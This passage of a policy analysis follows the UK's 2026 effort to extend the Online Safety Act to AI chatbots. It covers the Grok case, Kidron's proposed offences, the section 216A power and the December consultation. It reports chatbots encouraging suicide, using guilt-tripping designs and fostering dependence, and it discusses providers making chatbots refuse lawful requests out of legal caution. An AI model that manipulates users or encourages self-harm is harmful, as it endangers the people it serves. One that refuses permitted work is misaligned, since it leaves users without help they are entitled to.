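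That would remove most of the burden on hosts, but the rule would not cover someone who runs an open image model on a home computer, because there is no service provider to regulate. Criminal law has to deal with that person. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 made it an offence to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate CSAM, as an opinion article in PoliticsHome explained in May. The Act also made it an offence to make or supply nudification tools, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. But a general-purpose model that can do these things among many others may fall outside both offences, as Grok probably would have fallen outside the nudification ban.

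### Vague duties and refusals

Smith lists over-removal among critics' complaints about the Act, meaning that a company facing a large fine and an unclear duty will take down lawful material to be safe. He argues that people subject to a law should be able to predict with reasonable certainty what it requires of them. On social media, that predictability protects users as well as companies, because a platform that removes a post to comply with the Act affects the user's freedom of expression.

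The equivalent in a chatbot is a refusal. A nervous provider might stop its chatbot from discussing suicide with someone who wants help, explaining how a historical terrorist group worked, or writing a violent scene in a novel. Excessive caution is a greater danger with text than with CSAM, because whether text is criminal often depends on intent.

A refusal does less harm than removing a post in that nobody's published words disappear and the user can look elsewhere. But if every provider became equally cautious for the same legal reason, there would be fewer places to look. The Act's remedy is a code of practice, which under Schedule 4 must be clear and detailed enough for companies to understand what they have to do. Ofcom would need to write such a code for chatbots, with examples of permitted as well as prohibited responses.

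Smith's principle is awkward for Wright, who prefers broad duties because detailed rules go out of date. Both have a point, and a code that Ofcom revises often would partly satisfy them. But Ofcom has told the Lords committee that this is slow because it has to consult, gather evidence, consider human rights law and hear companies' objections.

### Other laws that might fit better

Rei-Anderson hoped the government would not extend the Act too hastily, because other routes existed. The main one was data protection law, and the ICO was already investigating X and xAI when he wrote. Data protection law suits the Grok case, since the abuse began with photographs of identifiable people, but it is of little use when a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, because the problem there is what the chatbot says rather than how the company obtained or used personal data.

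Kidron wanted to use the criminal law. The Lords approved her amendments on 18 March, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). One of them would have made it an offence to create or supply a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism or real-world violence, or that threatens national security. It would also have been a crime to supply a chatbot without first assessing this risk, or to fail to reduce a risk the provider had identified. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said the package would also outlaw coercive design and hold senior executives personally liable, according to Parallel Parliament.

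These offences would have applied directly to what a chatbot produces, and they would have frightened executives more than a fine does. But the first was very broad. Chatbot answers are unpredictable, so almost any provider's chatbot will eventually say something forbidden, and the published wording did not make guilt depend on how often this happened or how hard the company had tried to prevent it. The law firm RPC saw no immediate risk to developers but advised them to stress-test their safeguards.

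Lord Hanson, the minister who answered Kidron in April, said he and Kidron disagreed only about which approach would be most effective and enforceable, according to Parallel Parliament. He defended the government's choice as a coherent approach under a single Act. This is reasonable because companies would deal with one regulator and one set of concepts, but it does not address Rei-Anderson's doubt about whether those concepts fit.

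Kidron had also proposed a narrower rule in amendment 209, published by the UK Parliament. It would have required any online service, expressly including large language models, to assess how likely people were to use it to create child sexual abuse images. If a provider already regulated by the Act found a risk, it would have had two working days to report it to Ofcom, and would then have had to agree steps to reduce it. The duty concerned the making of images, whether or not anyone shared them, so it would have avoided the problem of spread. It covered only one kind of harm, though it is the one people disagree about least.

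Product safety law would take a different approach, requiring a check on whether a chatbot is safe before the public can use it. NSPCC's *Over three quarters of the UK public want child safety checks on new generative AI products* (2025) reported the children's charity's poll of 3,356 adults, in which more than three-quarters wanted such checks. Burrows called in February for a new Online Safety Act that would make product safety a condition of doing business in Britain. In June 2026 a group of organisations called for regulation of chatbots and companion services, and for stopping unsafe products from reaching the market, in IWF's *Collective recommendations for tackling online CSEA* (2026). These groups want the Online Safety Act to become more like product safety law, and are not asking ministers to leave chatbots out of it.

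### Lawful conversations that do harm

Child-safety campaigners mainly object that the government's plan would cover too little. Chris Sherwood, the NSPCC's chief executive, welcomed Starmer's promise in February but asked for AI tools to stop harmful content, a wider category than illegal content, "at the source".

Kidron gave the fullest version of the complaint, telling the Lords that the government's power covered only "illegal" harms and so left out coercive behaviour by chatbots. It also gave families nowhere to go for help. Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints, and the police do not treat a chatbot as a person, so they have no perpetrator to pursue when one harms a child. In April she said that ministers had still offered nothing on enforcement or redress.

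Her claim to the Lords that enforcement of the Act had so far produced one fine, of £55,000, was weaker. Ofcom had issued six fines by January. But her doubts about the Act's effectiveness have some support. Nearly three-quarters of 11- to 17-year-olds told Ofcom they had seen harmful content online, a share that has changed little since before the children's safety rules came into force. Wright told the Lords committee that new harms keep appearing, so a lack of improvement need not mean the Act has failed. The figures also don't measure the effect of the illegal content duties, which the government wants to extend and which are different from the children's duties.

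Lawyers and officials disagree about how much a rule limited to illegal content would leave out. DCMS lists content that encourages or assists suicide among the illegal material the new rule would cover. The law firm Stephenson Harwood describes chatbot material that encourages self-harm or suicide as dangerous but not illegal. Both are partly right, because encouraging suicide or serious self-harm is a crime in England and Wales only if the person doing it intends that result. A chatbot has no intention that a court would recognise, and its provider will almost never have wanted a user to die. Unless the new rules address this explicitly, companies could argue that a reply like those in the Setzer case is not illegal content. The Act would then apply to chatbots without clearly covering the harm that Kidron and the bereaved parents described.

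Other conversations fall outside any definition of illegal content. Children of the Digital Age, an Irish online safety education group, gives the example of a child who repeatedly asks a chatbot to settle arguments with friends. No single reply breaks a rule, but the child may stop talking to those friends. The group concludes from Ofcom's discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), that companies should test long conversations as well as single answers. Researchers do not yet know how common such dependence is or how it affects children.

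The government replies to these complaints that it is dealing with children separately. It plans to ban sexual conversations between chatbots and under-18s and to require breaks in their use, according to The News International. If those limits work, they would meet part of Kidron's objection. They would do nothing for adults, and the Online Safety Act does not in general require services to protect adults from lawful content. There are good reasons for that restraint, including the ones Smith gives. But the illegal content duties would not help an adult who becomes dependent on a chatbot that never says anything criminal, even if those duties covered every chatbot.

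## What became of the promise to cover all chatbots

In February the UK government promised to "force all AI chatbot providers" to obey the illegal content duties, but its proposed amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill would only "allow the government to require" this. That month the law firm Lewis Silkin left out the words "allow the government to" in a summary for clients, writing that the amendment would "require AI chatbot providers" to protect their users. Parliament eventually gave ministers the power to make a rule for chatbots, and as of 8 December 2026 they had just begun asking the public what it should contain.

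### How an enabling power works

The amendment gave ministers the power to make regulations, a form of law that Parliament approves but does not draft. Companies would have no new rules to obey until ministers used that power, which they might never do.

This power lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act itself, while many enabling powers only let them fill in details. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power, after the king who wanted his proclamations to have the force of law. Ministers accepted that label and also called the power "discretionary" in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), dated 2 March, which explained to Parliament why they wanted it.

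The government gave two reasons for not putting the duties in the bill. The first was speed, since with regulations it would not have to wait for another suitable bill each time the technology changed. The second was that it did not yet know what the duties should be. Chatbots work differently from search engines and social networks, and the government said it would lack evidence on which measures worked until it had consulted.

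The second reason is a good one, because duties written for social media may not suit chatbots. But it fits badly with what Starmer had said. Two weeks after he promised to cover "all AI bots", his government told Parliament it would make regulations "if the evidence supports this course of action". It added that the regulations might exempt some kinds of service, or apply only to those above a threshold.

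Ministers did put duties in the same bill where they had settled what they wanted. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a duty on social networks and search services to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a report. That duty applies to services the Online Safety Act already regulated, so it does not cover a picture that stays inside standalone Grok.

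### What ministers may change

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received royal assent, the final step in becoming law, on 29 April. Section 248 adds a new section 216A to the Online Safety Act, and it took effect the same day. It allows the secretary of state to amend "any provision" of the Online Safety Act by regulations, in order to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from:

- illegal AI-generated content;
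- the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, which are the crimes that the Online Safety Act requires companies to work actively to prevent.

The second purpose matters for AI tools that act for their users. If a fraudster tells such a tool to open accounts and send payment requests, each message might look harmless. A rule about illegal content could therefore miss the fraud, even though the service helped commit it.

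An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of the service. This definition is much broader than the one in the February notes, which referred only to chatbots outside the Act. It includes image generators and a shop's customer service bot. It also includes services that the Act already partly covers, so ministers could apply the duties to answers that ChatGPT generates from its training as well as to those it finds on the web.

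The regulations can give AI companies the same illegal content duties as social networks and search engines, or similar duties written for AI. They can cover every kind of illegal AI content, even where the equivalent duty on a social network covers only priority offences. Ministers can also require companies to report AI-generated CSAM, and can apply the Act's rules on fraudulent advertising. The regulations can give Ofcom powers to demand information, write codes of practice, charge fees and impose fines.

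Section 216A also gives ministers a way to settle whether a chatbot's words can count as illegal content when the crime depends on intent. Regulations made under it may change any part of the Online Safety Act that mentions a bot or an automated tool, including the relevant part of section 59. Ministers could therefore specify whose intent counts, or that nobody's does, but they are not required to.

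Ministers cannot change the Act's definition of "harm", or use this power to deal with a chatbot that manipulates a child without producing illegal content or helping anyone to commit a priority offence. The regulations can apply to foreign companies only if their services have links with the UK, as the Online Safety Act already requires for social networks and search engines.

Parliament must also approve the regulations under the draft affirmative procedure. The minister presents a draft, which becomes law only if both the Commons and the Lords vote for it. Neither House can amend the draft.

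The Act sets no deadline for making regulations. Section 249 requires the secretary of state to report to Parliament on progress by 31 December 2026, unless ministers have presented a draft before then. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which became law on the same day, is stricter about social media. Osborne Clarke notes that the secretary of state "must", rather than "may", use its new powers over children's access to online services. That Act requires a progress report within three months and any regulations within 12 months.

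### The objections to so wide a power

The Lords debated the government's clause on 18 March, less than five weeks after the Putney visit. Most speakers wanted Parliament to regulate chatbots, but several of them disliked the clause.

Baroness Kidron objected that the clause "creates powers but offers no promise of protection". According to Parallel Parliament, she told peers that officials had drafted its scope as widely as possible and intended to narrow it later, and that they could not promise her the final rules would cover generative AI or search.

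One of the peers who had signed her amendments called the new clause a "skeleton amendment", meaning that it left ministers to fill in the substance. The same peer also complained about the definitions, according to Westminster Brief, which carries the debate without speakers' names. In 2023 the Lords had spent a long time defining a search service and a user-to-user service, but the new clause explained only that "AI" is "short for artificial intelligence". The EU's AI Act has a detailed definition. The criticism still applies to the final text, which leaves ministers to decide what "AI-generated" means.

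Lord Davies of Gower, speaking for the Conservatives, called the clause "the Henry VIII power to end all Henry VIII powers". He warned that a future government led by Reform UK could use it to remove all regulation of AI, according to Parallel Parliament. That would be difficult, because the regulations must aim to reduce harm, and a court could strike down any that plainly increased it. But his worry has some basis, because section 216A allows ministers to exclude AI services from the Act's existing definitions as well as add them. A minister who found a harm-reducing reason could therefore take some chatbots out of the Act.

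Lord Russell of Liverpool, who had served on the committee that examines regulations for the Lords, had a more practical objection. He said departments often sent regulations without a useful explanation or any assessment of their effects. The committee had received several sets made under the Online Safety Act in the previous year, and he said none had impressed him much.

Lord Young of Acton, the director of the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, objected on free-speech grounds. He argued that illegal AI-generated content would presumably include anything "grossly offensive" under a 2003 communications law, and that this could include memes. Section 216A gives his argument some support, because it lets ministers extend the duties to all kinds of illegal content. A rule limited to CSAM, intimate images and terrorism would largely avoid the problem.

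Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, called the clause a "dangerous blank cheque" and set conditions for his party to consider supporting it. He wanted a stronger form of parliamentary approval for major decisions, which would let Parliament comment on a proposal before ministers finalised it. He wanted AI companies to give Ofcom technical documents about their systems. He also asked for a commitment that nobody would have to prove human intent behind AI-generated content, and for a promise from ministers not to use the power on services unrelated to AI.

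Lord Hanson replied for the government that ministers needed "breathing space" to consult and get the rules right, and that the Lords would be free to reject them. Kidron had exaggerated in saying that Parliament would have no oversight of the regulations, since both Houses must approve them. But this vote is a weak form of control, because peers who thought a draft too narrow would have to either accept it or leave chatbots with no new rule at all, and the Lords very rarely reject regulations.

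### Kidron's alternative

Kidron wanted to put the obligations in the bill itself, as criminal offences. Her package included the offence of supplying a chatbot that promotes terrorism or violence, and another offence about children, in amendment 433. Companies would have had to assess their chatbots' risks in writing, including those to privacy and those from their choice of models and training data. Clement-Jones said the amendments would also ban tricks such as making users feel guilty for ending a conversation, and would require chatbots to direct people to help when they asked about suicide or self-harm.

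These duties would not have depended on a later decision about what to require. But Davies identified a serious weakness in them. Offenders would have faced up to five years in prison, and he asked who would be guilty: the engineer, the employee who put the chatbot online, the managers, the investors or the chief executive. He also asked whether Apple would commit a crime by listing the app in its store. Kidron said she was willing to work with both sides of the House in the following weeks to perfect the wording.

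Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a peer from the governing Labour Party who had signed her amendments, thanked Hanson for moving further than he had expected, according to Parallel Parliament. But he thought Ofcom was too slow and lacked ambition, and that giving a minister more power would not fix this.

Peers voted for Kidron's amendment by 203 to 148, as de Wolfe reported for LBC. Later that evening, with fewer than half as many peers voting, they also accepted the government's clause, on which the whole promise now depends, by 83 to 64. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), the official record of the vote, shows that 81 of the 83 supporters were Labour peers. Kidron, Clement-Jones, Davies and Young all voted against the clause.

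### How the Commons and Lords settled it

The bill returned to the Commons on 14 April with both approaches in it. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, asked MPs to keep the power and remove Kidron's offences. According to Parallel Parliament's *Consideration of Lords amendments* (2026), she argued that regulation was more proportionate than criminal law and would apply to companies abroad. She also said the government wanted to consult experts before deciding on the details.

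She added that Kidron's amendments would miss image generators and AI toys. She was right about some image generators, because Kidron had defined a chatbot as a system that mimics a human or human conversation, which excludes tools that only make pictures. The argument does not apply to Grok, which both converses and makes pictures.

Jones also described the power as if it already imposed a duty. She told MPs it meant that chatbots such as Grok "will have to proactively remove" illegal intimate images or face enforcement. Later in the same speech, she accurately described it as a power to make regulations.

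MPs from both main parties pressed her. Dame Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative, said aircraft makers do not wait for a crash before thinking about safety, and asked why ministers would not require companies to design chatbots safely from the start. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the science and technology committee, accepted the decision to reject Kidron's ban but complained that enforcement was slow or absent even where the Act covered a chatbot. She asked for action before the end of the year. Jones promised to work with the technology department "to do what we can as quickly as we can".

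Instead of the offences, the government offered the progress report that became section 249. When the bill came back to the Lords on 16 April, Kidron said that at every stage she had "been met with process, not action", according to Parallel Parliament, and that ministers had agreed to meet her only after publishing their offer. Hanson replied that the report would help Parliament check on progress. Kidron forced a vote on keeping her offences and lost by 115 to 121, according to UK Parliament.

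It was her second defeat over the bill. On 2 March she had lost a vote by 121 to 145, according to UK Parliament, on her narrower proposal for a duty to assess whether a service could generate child sexual abuse images. That proposal would have applied to standalone Grok and did not involve the difficult questions about intent and lawful speech. If the government had accepted it, the law would have placed at least one firm duty on chatbots that the Online Safety Act did not already cover.

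Kidron's broader offences would not necessarily have brought quick results. Parliament passed the offence of creating intimate images in 2025, but ministers did not bring it into force for months, and set a date only after the Grok dispute embarrassed them. They might have delayed her offences too, while lawyers worked out who would be criminally liable.

### A new government

On the day the bill became law, MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported that chatbots were "set to be brought into scope". Starmer had promised to "go at speed". He announced his resignation less than two months after the bill became law, and Andy Burnham succeeded him.

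Ministers who had not made the promise became responsible for carrying it out. Online safety moved from Kendall's old department, DSIT, to DCMS, under Lisa Nandy. Kanishka Narayan, who had met Kidron during the April negotiations, was still online safety minister in early June, but Ian Murray had the job by December.

On 8 September Nandy told the Commons what the new government would do next to protect children online. Her statement, in Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), concerned nude images on children's phones and tablets and did not mention chatbots. In June the Starmer government had given technology companies three months to show how they would stop children from taking, sharing or viewing such images. Nandy said that Apple and Google had offered "significant commitments", including blocking nude images instead of blurring them, but that these did not match the scale of the problem,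 so the government would legislate.

With phones, the government made a public demand, set a deadline and threatened a law, which was close to the method Starmer credited with beating X over Grok. The companies made some concessions, but ministers found them insufficient and went ahead with the law. Nandy said she would reconsider if the companies introduced adequate protections first.

She also told MPs to expect the government to act "more quickly and more decisively from now on". Ministers already had the power they needed for chatbots, but they didn't take the next public step for another three months.

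### The consultation of 8 December

The seven-week consultation opened on 8 December. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government wanted views on how to close the gaps, not on whether to close them. This was a firmer position than in March, when ministers said they would act only if the evidence supported it.

The main proposal on legal form is a new category of AI services, which Ofcom would oversee. Section 216A would also have allowed ministers to widen the existing categories, for example by declaring that a private chatbot is a user-to-user service. A separate category is better because it avoids treating a conversation with a machine as something users share with each other, and it lets ministers write duties for what a model generates. However, ministers would have to define where the new category begins and ends. Grok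 on X is part of a social network and can generate AI content, so X could face two sets of duties for the same picture unless ministers specify in the regulations which set applies.

The consultation asks which services the new rules should cover. DCMS mentions image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf, and The News International adds coding tools. These are very different from the companion chatbots that peers discussed in March. There is a case for including coding tools, since someone could use one to build a nudification app, which it is a crime to supply under the Crime and Policing Act. But most people use coding tools for other things, and a full risk assessment would be a heavy burden for a small company that has only added a coding assistant to its product.

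The plan is now both broader and narrower than Starmer's "all AI bots", because it could cover tools that nobody would call a bot and exempt some chatbots. Its reach will depend on the targeted exemptions, on which the government is also consulting. A sensible exemption would depend on the risk a service poses, because one based only on a company's size could leave a small companion site like Novi's outside the rules.

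DCMS wants providers to check whether their services could generate illegal content and to make that less likely. Ofcom could investigate providers that failed to do so and fine them up to the Act's existing maximum. According to Reuters, the risks ministers have in mind include child sexual abuse material, intimate images, fraud, terrorist content and material that encourages suicide or self-harm.

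Jones had told MPs in April that chatbots would have to remove illegal images. By December the emphasis was on preventing services from producing them, which makes more sense for private conversations. This also partly meets Dinenage's request for safe design, though only for illegal content.

The key detail for parents whose children died after talking to chatbots is whether the regulations will specify whose intent counts when a chatbot encourages suicide.

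Murray explained the need for new rules much as Starmer had in February. "Technology is moving faster than ever before," he said, and the rules had to be "effective, proportionate, and future proof". The consultation closes on 26 January 2027. DCMS says the government will then consider the responses and put regulations before Parliament during 2027, but it has not named a month.

### From the promise to the earliest enforcement

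| Date | Step | Days since the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2026 | Starmer promises to act on "all AI bots" | 0 |
| 18 March | The Lords vote for the power and for Kidron's offences | 30 |
| 16 April | The Lords give up Kidron's offences | 59 |
| 29 April | The power becomes law | 72 |
| 8 September | Nandy's statement on children's online safety | 204 |
| 8 December | The consultation opens | 295 |
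| 31 December | Progress report due | 318 |
| 26 January 2027 | The consultation closes | 344 |
| Later in 2027 | Ministers present regulations, and both Houses vote | Not known |
| After approval | The duties begin, and Ofcom can enforce them | Not known |

Most of the delay came after Parliament had passed the power, which it did quickly, in 72 days. Another 223 days went by before ministers consulted on how to use it, three-quarters of the time between the promise and the consultation. The change of prime minister and the move to another department probably explain part of this gap, but they do not explain all of it, because Starmer's government already knew in March that it would have to consult. It could have asked about illegal content in its large consultation on children's lives online, which ran from March to May and covered limits on children's use of chatbots.

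The government does not plan to present regulations until 2027, so it cannot use the exception that would have let it skip the progress report. The report can describe a consultation that is still open.

Enforcement could begin in 2027 only if ministers write the regulations quickly, Parliament approves them without trouble and the duties start soon afterwards. The history of the Online Safety Act suggests a longer wait. It became law in October 2023, and its illegal content duties began about 17 months later, in March 2025, according to Woodhouse. If Parliament approved the chatbot regulations in June 2027 and the same interval followed, the duties would begin in November 2028.

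Ofcom should be able to move faster this time. Smith attributes much of the delay after 2023 to the dozens of documents that Ofcom had to write and consult on, and a rule for chatbots should need far fewer. Ofcom can also adapt its existing codes on illegal content. But companies would still need guidance on how to assess a system whose answers nobody can list in advance, and time to carry out the assessment.

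In January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X seven days after first contacting it. When the consultation closes, the promise to do the same with other chatbots will be 344 days old, about 49 times as long, and no regulations will yet be before Parliament. The comparison slightly overstates Ofcom's speed, because opening an investigation is much easier than finishing one, and Ofcom had still made no finding about X by early December. It is also harsh on ministers, since Ofcom could act within a week only because Parliament had passed the Online Safety Act more than two years earlier and the duties were already in force.

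No such law applied to chatbots outside the Act in December 2026. If one of them had begun producing images like Grok's on the day the consultation opened, Ofcom could have written to the company that day, as it wrote to xAI in January, but a week later it still could not have opened an investigation into how the chatbot made them.
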